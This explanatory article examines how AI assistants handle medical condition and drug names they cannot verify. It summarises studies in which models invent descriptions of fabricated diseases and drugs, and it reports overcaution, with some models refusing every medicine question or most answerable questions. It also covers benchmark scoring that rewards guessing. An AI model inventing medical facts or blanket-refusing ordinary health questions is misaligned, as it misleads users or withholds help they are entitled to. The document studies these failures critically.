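# How an AI assistant should respond when a user names a medical condition or drug it cannot verify

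## What it means for a condition to be unverifiable

People who ask an AI assistant about their health often name a disease, syndrome, drug or supplement. An *unverified name* is one for which the assistant cannot confirm the meaning or that the thing exists. It may be a real diagnosis that the assistant does not recognize, a real drug sold under a foreign brand name, or something that somebody made up.

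An assistant could meet a condition or drug it cannot verify in many conversations. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in June 2026 use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. An unfamiliar name may well have come from a doctor, so the assistant should not assume that the user found it online.

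Suppose an assistant has no reliable record of the name "Jordan syndrome", and a user writes: "I've had seizures and bad balance since I was little. The genetics clinic says it's Jordan syndrome, from a faulty gene. What should I be taking for it?"

One bad reply is to make up an answer. The assistant might say that Jordan syndrome is an inflammation of the inner ear, that it usually eases by age thirty, and that most patients do well on a diuretic and a low-salt diet. None of this is true, and the user may act on it.

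Another bad reply tells the user that there is no such condition, that they probably misheard the clinic, and that stress can bring on episodes like theirs. But Jordan syndrome exists. The case report *Jordan syndrome due to PPP2R5D gene mutation* describes a rare disorder of brain development that comes from mutations in a single gene, with seizures, low muscle tone and delayed speech or movement among its features. It puts the number of reported cases worldwide at about 211. (A large current model may know the name. The example concerns an assistant that does not, and every assistant will meet some name of which that is true.)

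### Four claims in one message

The message makes four claims, and an assistant is in a different position to assess each one. Both replies treat them as a single claim to accept or reject.

- *I have these symptoms.* The assistant has to take this on report. It can ask when the seizures began or what they look like, but it cannot examine anyone, and a doubtful name gives it no reason to doubt the seizures.
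- *This name exists.* This is a public fact, and the assistant can check it in medical papers and in registries, the maintained lists of diseases or drugs. Examples are ICD-11 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases), Orphanet (for rare diseases) and RxNorm (for drug names in the United States).
- *The name applies to me.* Here the assistant is back to taking the user's word. It can compare the symptoms described with the published picture of the disease and point out a mismatch, but confirming a diagnosis takes records, tests and usually a clinician.
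- *It has this cause or treatment.* The general half of this claim is checkable: whether a gene fault causes Jordan syndrome, whether a given drug treats it. Whether that gene is at fault in this user is again a matter of report, unless the user shares the test result.

Confirming that a named condition exists does not show that the user has it. CBS News' *Teen's mystery illness diagnosed after a lifetime of symptoms* (2026) describes Lucia Adarve, who by age 18 had been diagnosed with epilepsy, lupus, fibromyalgia, ADHD and dyslexia. All five conditions exist, but none fully matched her symptoms, and no treatment seemed to help. She was finally diagnosed with Jordan syndrome. An assistant that had looked up "lupus" and gone on to discuss lupus treatment would have confirmed that the condition exists without confirming that it explained her symptoms.

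Nobody can check the treatment for a condition without knowing which condition the name refers to. But an assistant can still discuss the symptoms, since the user in the example has seizures whether or not the assistant can identify "Jordan".

### Terms for what a reply does

*Validation* means telling a person that their experience is real and their reaction understandable, without agreeing about its cause or name. Because validation concerns the symptoms and the distress, an assistant can offer it before checking anything.

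*Endorsement* means treating the named condition as established, for example by describing its symptoms or treatment. A reply can endorse a condition without stating that it exists, since advice on the dose implies that it does. *Dismissal* means rejecting or belittling the person's report along with the name.

Two further terms describe errors about whether a condition or drug exists. *False acceptance* is treating a condition or drug that does not exist as real. *False denial* is saying or implying that a real one does not exist.

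These errors can occur separately. The reply about the inner ear is not a false acceptance, because Jordan syndrome is real, but it still contains invented medical information. The reply that blames stress is both a false denial and a dismissal, but an assistant could politely deny that a real drug exists, or accept that a syndrome exists and still treat the user as a hypochondriac.

### Why a name may be unfamiliar

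The simplest reason is spelling, since a user who heard a name once, perhaps in a second language, types what it sounded like. Foreign names are riskier because they can look familiar. The safety notice *Drug brand name may not have same ingredient in another country* describes an American who took Dilacor XR, a brand of the blood-pressure drug diltiazem, and ran out while travelling in Serbia. A pharmacist there refilled the prescription with Dilacor, which in Serbia is digoxin, a drug that slows the heartbeat. The man kept taking it at home, added an extra tablet a day because it did not seem to work, and by the third day had vomiting, headaches and chest pain. If he had mentioned "Dilacor" to an assistant, it would probably have recognised the name but assumed the wrong drug. This is why the definition of an unverified name covers what the name means as well as whether it exists. In Pharmacy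 Times (2006), officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited more than 100 American brand names with foreign counterparts that look or sound dangerously similar.

Some names are too new to appear in a model's training data. Every language model has a *knowledge cutoff*, a date after which that data holds little or nothing. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) includes Hovilpri, approved on 9 October for certain herpes lesions in adults with weakened immune systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released that September, and the FDA approved 23 novel drugs between the start of July and Hovilpri's approval. Claude Haiku 4.5, on sale at the same time, had a cutoff of February 2025, before any of the year's 46 approvals. The later line-up in Anthropic's *Models overview* shows a June 2026 cutoff for all four models, which is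 still before Hovilpri's approval. Trials of an active ingredient are usually published for years before approval, so a model's training data may cover pritelivir, the substance in Hovilpri, but not the brand name.

The cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. Haiku 4.5's most reliable knowledge ends in February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. The model might have only partial knowledge of a drug launched between those dates.

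Rare diseases account for many unfamiliar names. Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *An Underexplored Frontier*, give the usual estimate of more than 7,000 rare diseases, which together affect some 300 million people. They searched seven databases for studies of using language models to educate these patients and found twelve, most of which relied on prepared question sets, so there is little evidence on how assistants talk with people who have a rare diagnosis. Many of these diseases also have several names. Jordan syndrome, for example, is also called Houge-Janssens syndrome 1, PPP2R5D-related neurodevelopmental disorder, and autosomal dominant mental retardation type 35.

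Other names are common in speech but rare in medical writing. "El salto" (the jump) is a sudden lurch or churning in the upper abdomen that people in Spanish-speaking Caribbean communities associate with worry. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, does not include it. Barcelo, Blair and colleagues (2025), in *A Hispanic Female Presenting With the Cultural Syndrome “El Salto”*, report that the term is common but the literature on it is thin. Their patient, an 87-year-old woman born in Cuba, had felt it since her teens, as her mother and grandmother had, and did not think it needed a doctor. Her psychiatrists diagnosed generalised anxiety and major depression. For such cases they suggest a sentence that begins "It makes sense that you experience el salto during stress", which is validation in the sense above. The rest of the sentence links the feeling to anxiety,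 a claim about cause that they could make because they had interviewed the patient at length.

An assistant may know the name of a contested illness and still have no settled account of it to give. For example, the World Health Organization recognised long COVID in 2021, but Sargeant, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contested illness and communication* that it may count as contested because its mechanisms are unknown, its diagnosis is uncertain and many patients report that clinicians dismissed them.

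Discredited names are hard to handle because the condition itself may still be real. Polycystic ovary syndrome affects one in eight women of reproductive age. In May 2026, after a 14-year process involving 56 patient and professional organisations, it was renamed polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, or PMOS. According to Endocrine News' *Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome*, researchers had found no increase in abnormal ovarian cysts in the condition, so the old name was misleading. The illness itself has not changed, and MCHRI's *Terminology Update* (2026), from the Monash University centre that led the renaming, notes that the recommendations in the international guideline stay the same. If an assistant told a patient that "polycystic ovary syndrome has been discredited", it would be correct about the name but would wrongly imply that the patient's illness isn't real.

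The new name creates the opposite risk, because Claude Sonnet 5's January 2026 cutoff predates it. Without a search, a model with that cutoff could tell a woman with one of the world's most common hormonal disorders that it has never heard of her condition, or that no such condition exists. A model's failure to recognize a name is poor evidence that the condition is rare, let alone that it doesn't exist.

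Finally, some names are made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", an eye complaint supposedly caused by screens. Chatbots later described it as real.

These cases can look identical to an assistant that doesn't recognise the name. Yet most of them involve something real, whether a disease, a drug or a recognisable kind of distress. The exceptions are fabricated names and discredited names for diagnoses that medicine has abandoned entirely. Some kinds of case may be more common than others, so this doesn't show how likely any particular name is to refer to something real, but it does show that a flat denial can be wrong in many ways.

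### Training data, search and the empty result

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Training leaves it with billions of numerical settings, not a library of entries it can look up. When a user asks about a disease, a model working alone uses those settings to generate a likely continuation. If the training text discussed the disease thousands of times, that continuation is mostly true. If the disease came up only a handful of times, or never, the model can still generate fluent sentences, and false ones can read just like true ones.

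An assistant with a search tool can send a query to a search engine or database and use the results to write its answer. This lets it discuss Hovilpri or PMOS despite an earlier training cutoff. OpenAI told the news site Axios that its GPT-5 models are more likely to browse for the latest research when the subject is health, and more likely to ask follow-up questions (*40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026).

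A search can also fail to verify a real condition. The result depends on the words of the query, what the search engine or database covers, and the quality of the pages it returns. For example, the rare-disease database of the US National Institutes of Health lists Jordan syndrome as "intellectual disability-macrocephaly-hypotonia-behavioral abnormalities syndrome". The Spanish synonyms in that record are equivalents of Houge-Janssens syndrome type 1 and PPP2R5D-related neurodevelopmental disorder, and none includes "Jordan". If a Spanish-speaking parent asked about "síndrome de Jordan", an assistant that looked for the term in that list of synonyms would find nothing, although the database has an entry for the disease.

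An empty search result shows only that the search did not find the name. It may justify saying "I could not find this name", and it may lower the assistant's confidence that the condition exists, more so after a wide search than a narrow one. But an empty result does not by itself justify saying "this condition does not exist". For that, the assistant needs a source that explains the name and shows that it refers to nothing real. Bixonimania has such a source, because its inventors have explained publicly that they made it up, and they also say so in one of their fake papers. A search for the word would return both the inventors' account and papers by scientists who cited the hoax as genuine, so the assistant would have to read the pages to know which to believe.

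## What language models do with medical names that do not exist

Chatbots that described bixonimania as real may have been drawing on the fake papers about it. To test how a model responds to a name that no source mentions, researchers invent one, put it in a prompt and read the reply. Any description of the invented condition or drug is false, so researchers don't have to judge whether the medicine in it is sound.

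Testing a model on fabricated names measures false acceptance. Measuring false denial requires real names too, because a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would score perfectly on the fabricated ones.

### Invented conditions, tests and signs

In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians checked. Each case included one made-up disease, lab test, or finding from an examination or scan. HealthDay (2025) lists examples, including a test called "serum neurostatin", a "cardiac spiral sign", and two diseases, Casper-Lew Syndrome and Helkand Disease. The cases came in short and long versions with the same medical content.

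Omar and colleagues gave the 300 cases to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, under three settings, for a total of 5,400 outputs. The settings were the default, an added cautionary prompt, and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word, and at zero the model takes the most likely one. They counted an output as a hallucination, meaning false content that a model generates, if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

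Hallucination rates ranged from 50 to 82%. The abstract gives that range for all the prompting methods, but GPT-4o's rate was 23% with the caution, so the range must cover only the runs without it. Medical Economics (2025) also reports the top figure, which it gives as 83%, for runs with no safety measures.

The false descriptions were short and believable. One model called Casper-Lew Syndrome "a rare neurological condition" with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Helkand Disease was described as "a rare genetic disorder" that causes poor absorption of food and diarrhoea. Fever, a stiff neck and headache are the classic signs of meningitis, a medical emergency. A user who had those symptoms and believed they had Casper-Lew Syndrome could read the answer as confirmation that nothing new was wrong.

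The cautionary prompt was a single line that, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, reminded the model that the information provided might be inaccurate. It also told the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. With this prompt, the mean hallucination rate across the six models, meaning how often they elaborated on the fabricated detail, fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. One of the senior researchers described this as cutting the errors "nearly in half", which fits GPT-4o better than the average, where the drop was a third.

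Lowering the temperature brought no significant improvement. This seems to be because a confident invented description was often the most likely reply. If the descriptions had come from random sampling, choosing the most likely word each time should have removed many of them. The short versions of the cases produced slightly more hallucinations than the long ones. Users' questions are often short, but the difference was too small to support a strong conclusion.

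These figures are only a rough guide to how models would answer a patient's question. The prompts were case descriptions like those a clinician might submit, with the fabricated term as one detail among several, whereas a user who asks "what should I take for Casper-Lew Syndrome?" makes the name the focus. That could make a model more likely to identify the name as strange, or more likely to explain it as if it were real. The rates also combine results for fabricated conditions, tests and signs.

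Every case in the experiment contained something fabricated, so it could not show whether the warning also made models doubt real but rare diagnoses. A developer would need to know this before adding such a warning to every conversation. Users can do less to protect themselves. HealthDay advises people to avoid made-up terms when they ask AI medical questions, but this does not help someone who heard the term at a clinic and believes it is real.

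### Invented drug names

Drug names are easier to invent in bulk. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) created 2,000 names of nonexistent medicines by mixing or swapping words from a list of 250,000 medicine names, then checking that the results were not already on the list. They invented names for 6,000 animals, plants and bacteria in a similar way, and asked 13 models to describe each item with prompts such as "Can you describe the medicine …?" Another language model judged whether each answer treated the item as real, and agreed with human judges about 95% of the time.

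All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't cover newer models. Across the four kinds of name, false acceptance rates ranged from 11% for the largest Llama model to 95% for a small Mistral model. Most models did better on medicines than on living things. GPT-4o accepted 22% of the invented medicines and 91% of the invented bacteria.

The same benchmark included 5,000 short questions that a model should be able to answer from Wikipedia, and recorded how often each model declined to try. Those questions are about general knowledge and not medicine, but next to the medicine results they show what some of the low rates cost. (The number before the "B" in a model's name gives its size in billions of numerical settings.)

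| Model | Invented medicines accepted | Answerable general questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 9% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 96% | 1% |

Google's two Gemma models have a rate of zero in the table because they refused every question about a medicine, whether or not the medicine existed. Bang and colleagues entered the zero after checking a sample of the answers. This blanket refusal did not apply to invented bacteria, and the same models accepted 88 and 90% of those names. They had no special ability to spot a fabricated drug, and they would also have refused to answer a user's question about an ordinary prescription.

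Llama-3.1-8B has nearly the same problem. It accepted few invented medicines but declined five out of six questions that it should have been able to answer. However, accepting fewer invented medicines does not always mean refusing more questions. GPT-4o refused far less often than Llama-3.3-70B and accepted only about half as many invented medicines.

Mixing existing names produces some odd results, a few of which a reader might spot, but a fabricated drug name is more convincing when it follows the rules for real ones. The World Health Organization standardises many of the word parts in drug names to indicate the class of drug. A name ending in "-cillin", for example, should belong to a penicillin-type antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the American Medical Association's list of these word parts to build matched sets of three names. One set consists of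 ampicillin, which is real; "dimicillin", which has an invented beginning and the real ending; and "dimiglimto", which is nonsense throughout. They searched Google for each invented drug-like name to confirm that no such drug existed.

The study tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Google's medical model MedGemma-1.5. In a multiple-choice task, the models had to say what a drug was, and one of the four options was "non-existent drug". In an open task, they answered questions a user might ask, such as whether the drug is effective for a given condition. In both tasks, the models accepted names like dimicillin more readily than pure nonsense. They did so even when the question was simply "What is …?" and when the stem was an everyday word. For example, models tended to treat "tablecillin" as a real medication and make up properties for it.

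Larger models were not safer on the multiple-choice task. Llama-3.1-70B and the Gemini models inferred a drug class from a name's ending more strongly than the small models did, presumably because they had learned the endings better. On the open questions, two small models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, performed worst. They often treated real names, invented drug-like names and nonsense as valid medicines.

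The inference is reasonable. Drug names have standard endings so that people can guess the class of an unfamiliar drug, and if a user has misspelt the name of a real antibiotic, "-cillin" is a useful clue. But the models presented the guess as knowledge of that particular drug. Mo and colleagues found that the models rarely disclosed that they were relying on the ending.

Because this test included real drugs as well as invented ones, it could show some of the downside of caution. Prompting the models to reason step by step made them less likely to accept the invented drugs but slightly worse at recognising the real ones.

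A further analysis suggests why real drug names are hard to separate from invented ones, at least for small models. For each of 653 real drugs, Mo and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct definition, then replaced the name with nonsense and measured it again. The real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1 for 384 of the drugs with OLMo-3-7B, 250 with Qwen2.5-7B and 242 with Meditron3-7B. On this measure, each model barely distinguished a large share of real drugs from gibberish. The models behind the main consumer assistants are far larger and should recognise many more drugs.

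A name may not need a drug-like ending to be mistaken for a drug. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models can discern fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues' summary of that work, models mistook the names of Pokémon for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. This failure differs from the one with Casper-Lew Syndrome because the models' training data probably included a good deal about Pokémon. The correct meaning was therefore available, but the surrounding list seems to have outweighed it. The same could happen when a user pastes in a list of medicines and one entry is a typing error or a brand of vitamin.

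*RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests how well four models read Indian outpatient prescriptions. They include models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2. The prescribed drugs are real, and most of the fabrications were in the generic name (the active ingredient). This is never printed on the prescription, so the model has to supply it from its own knowledge. Models more often read a real entry and attached a made-up ingredient to it than invented a whole drug. An assistant could make the same mistake with "Dilacor" by correctly accepting that the drug exists but giving false information about what is in it.

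Muse Spark 1.2 fabricated least, but its overall rate was less than 0.2 percentage points below GPT-5.6's. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors about medicines than GPT-5.6 but more errors in total, because it filled in more fields. The benchmark contains no made-up drugs, so it does not test whether these newer models would accept one.

### False claims from doctors and from strangers

Users seldom give a name without context. They say a specialist diagnosed it or everyone in their support group has it, or they paste in a hospital letter. The Mount Sinai group that studied invented conditions examined this kind of context in a larger study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. That study tested false medical claims, most of them bad advice about real conditions, so it is only indirect evidence about fabricated names.

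The study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and more than a million. The model families included ChatGPT, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral, according to *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*.

The false claims came from three sources. Two physicians inserted one bad recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians also picked 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums, and the team added 300 simulated cases. The team then presented each claim in a neutral wording, with only a request to check it for errors, and in ten other wordings that each used a faulty style of argument. In one of these, a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience was said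 to endorse the recommendation.

Science-Based Medicine reports that the models accepted 32% of the false claims when the wording was neutral. Acceptance rose to 35% with the endorsement from a senior doctor and to 34% with a warning that ignoring the advice would set off a chain of disasters. The article calls the effect of these two wordings dramatic in one passage and very slight in another, but "very slight" better describes a rise of two or three percentage points. Most of the other wordings lowered acceptance. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that it fell to about one in eight when the prompt appealed to popularity.

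The source of the claim seemed to matter much more. Models accepted 46% of the false recommendations in discharge notes and 9% of the forum myths. In one note, the inserted advice was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

The gap between 46% and 9% mixes the effect of style with the effect of content, because the clinical and forum sets contained different claims. The forum set included ideas such as putting garlic in the rectum, which sound wrong in any style and which other people have probably debunked online. Advice to avoid citrus before a laboratory test sounds like something a hospital might say. Science-Based Medicine concludes that models are more likely to accept false claims in clinical prose than in chatty prose, but it mistakenly describes the forum posts as the same claims in casual language. The comparison between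 wordings is cleaner, because the team changed the framing and kept the claim.

The researchers found the low forum figure encouraging, since patients usually write informally. That is reasonable, but patients also quote their doctors and paste in letters from them. The message about Jordan syndrome quoted a clinic, and on this evidence the phrase "the genetics clinic says" would make a model only a little more likely to accept the name. A pasted letter might have a larger effect. In either case the clinic may well be right, so it would be a mistake to train an assistant to distrust such phrases.

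GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims in this larger study, whereas it elaborated on 53% of the fabricated details in the earlier one, or 23% with the caution. The comparison is rough because the material differed. But the prompts in the larger study included a direct question about whether the text contained anything false, and the default prompts in the earlier study did not. We would expect this pattern if models often miss planted errors because nothing in the prompt tells them to look for one. Users who ask about their own diagnosis also don't usually ask the model whether the condition exists.

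Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64% of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, while those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%, although a mid-sized model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest practical rate. One other model had a very low rate only because it declined to answer in the required format, much as the older Gemma models had "passed" on medicines by refusing to discuss them. The Lancet comment in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* notes that medically tuned models did consistently worse than general ones. With the results for Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, that makes two separate studies in which extra medical training failed to protect against invented medicine, so a company building a health assistant should not assume that it will.

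### From test rates to ordinary use

These percentages don't estimate how often assistants mislead real users about fabricated conditions, because the researchers chose prompts that would expose the failure. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) likewise call their audit of orthodontic answers a stress test, not a survey of natural use. The results also depend on the models tested. GPT-4o, the best performer in both Mount Sinai studies, dates from 2024, and many assistants can now search the web. The Mount Sinai team listed such retrieval tools among the things it would test next, so the 2025 rates presumably describe models working from memory.

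The share of fabricated names is also far higher in tests than in real use. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 users each mention a name their assistant does not recognise, and 950 of the names are real, though perhaps misspelt, while 50 are fabricated. At the 66% mean rate from the 2025 study, the assistant would accept 33 of the 50 fabricated names. The cautionary prompt would reduce that to 22, preventing 11 errors. But if the prompt also led the assistant to deny that 2% of the 950 real names exist, it would add 19 errors.

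Whether that would be a bad exchange depends on the replies. Confidently giving a dose for an imaginary drug may do more harm than politely saying "I don't think that exists", but a false denial that leads someone to stop taking a real medicine may do more harm than either. It also depends on the 2%, which the 2025 study could not measure. Mo and colleagues saw a slight loss of real drugs with step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the true figure may not be zero.

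## Why a model answers as if it knew the name

A model can decline to describe a name it has never encountered, and some of the models in the tests above often did. Three things make it more likely to answer: the name may register inside the model as familiar, developers compare models on benchmarks that mostly give no credit for "I don't know", and a question such as "what should I take for Casper-Lew Syndrome?" implies that the syndrome exists. Much of the research on familiarity used the names of athletes, songs and cities, so applying it to medical names is partly inference.

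### How a name registers as familiar

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before it produces a reply. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these activations for signs of whether the model can recall facts about a named thing. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components of which only a few are active at once, to look for components that responded almost only to known names or almost only to unknown ones.

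Researchers found components that distinguish known names from unknown ones, mostly in the middle layers, and the best ones worked for all four kinds of name tested. In the smaller model, a component for known names was active for "Michael Jordan" (the basketball player), and one for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan". A misspelt disease name might therefore register as unknown even though the model has plenty of information about the disease.

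Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these components affect the reply by altering them and asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Without these changes, the model refused some of the questions. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, it refused nearly all of them, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they edited the model so that it could no longer produce that component, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had otherwise refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

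*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers built a simplified copy of the model from parts that people can interpret, called features, and traced how the features influence one another. They then tested their account by changing features in the original model.

When the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it had no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. They traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the default, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially switched on the "known" features for the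 Batkin question, Haiku gave a false answer, naming a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

On this account, a model says "I don't know" by default, and recognising a name turns that default off. The model can then answer wrongly if it recognises a name but lacks the fact that the user wants. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. It had declined without any intervention when they asked about a less famous researcher.

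These are single cases in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features greatly to get interesting effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Medical names could be especially prone to half-recognition because so many are built from meaningful parts. Researchers at Northeastern University generated the sentence "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Neither the drug nor the disease exists, but "-stat" is a common drug ending, "-emia" marks a condition of the blood, and "candidemia" is a real bloodstream infection. Casper-Lew Syndrome looks like the many real syndromes named after two doctors. Such familiar parts might activate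 enough "known" features to turn off the default refusal, as Karpathy's name did. This would help explain why models accepted "dimicillin" more readily than pure nonsense, but neither interpretability study tested medical names.

There is also some evidence that a well-formed name does not necessarily look familiar to a model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The invented names followed the normal patterns of Polish names, but measures of how concentrated the activations were, taken before the model wrote a word, separated them from famous names almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and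 1 is perfect.)

Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from Polish models, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, and found two refusals and one hedged reply. The models had a signal that a name was unfamiliar, but it almost never led to an "I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a chat model's later training connects an existing signal of this kind to refusal. The Polish models seem to have hardly any such connection.

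Familiarity with a name also did not reliably predict a correct answer. Even the smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones, but under strict marking it gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model did so for 19, or 33 under more lenient marking. A wrong answer about "Dilacor" could likewise come from a model whose activations mark the name as familiar.

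### Why grading rewards a guess

The incentive argument comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers. One part of the argument covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the other covers everything afterwards.

In the first stage, a model can learn spelling from its regularities, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the writing of true statements with the sorting of statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

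error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

where δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. Both subtracted terms are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and training has gone well. If nothing in the text distinguishes the true birthday from the other 364 dates, the model sorts badly, and so it must also write falsehoods.

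A model can give false answers even if its training text contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Some facts about rare diseases, such as which gene is at fault, probably resemble birthdays, though others can be inferred from general medicine.

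Later training could in principle teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but the second part of the argument is that the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing can never lower the score. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

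They propose a penalty for errors, stated in the question itself. The instructions name a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, which is a slip.)

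Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about diseases, and each knows 60 answers. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The other guesses on those 40 and gets 4 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

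A developer who looked only at the usual score would choose the model that gave 36 false answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the questions came with an explanation of how they would be marked, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

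The 2026 paper also tested a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced the number of right ones, so a team that ranked its models by accuracy would have a reason to reject the fix.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but its link to any particular false answer is less direct. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores shape development, but they do not measure how much of a model's guessing those scores cause. Developers also train models not to guess, as Haiku's default refusal shows. The argument better explains why guessing has survived that training. Search does not remove the incentive, since a model that finds nothing can still expect a better score by guessing. But OpenAI's *Why language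 models hallucinate* rejects the idea that such errors are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

Most benchmark questions have an answer, so a guess will sometimes be right, but no description of a fabricated condition such as Casper-Lew Syndrome can be right. A model that has learned to guess about obscure real diseases may not be able to tell that this one doesn't exist.

### Accepting what the question takes for granted

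A question with a *false presupposition* takes a mistaken belief for granted. "What should I take for Casper-Lew Syndrome?" asks about treatment and presupposes that the disease exists. People often use presuppositions to pass on new information. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", listeners accept that there is a sister without asking for proof. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) points out that this habit makes conversation efficient but draws attention away from what is presupposed. Language models learn from text written by people who talk this way.

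Reasoning before answering helps a little. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models that do this on questions about health, science and general knowledge. These models were 2 to 11% more accurate than models that don't, but they still left 26 to 42% of the false presuppositions unchallenged. The result also depended on how strongly the question expressed the assumption. This is awkward for a health assistant, because a user who has lived with a diagnosis for years will naturally mention it as settled fact.

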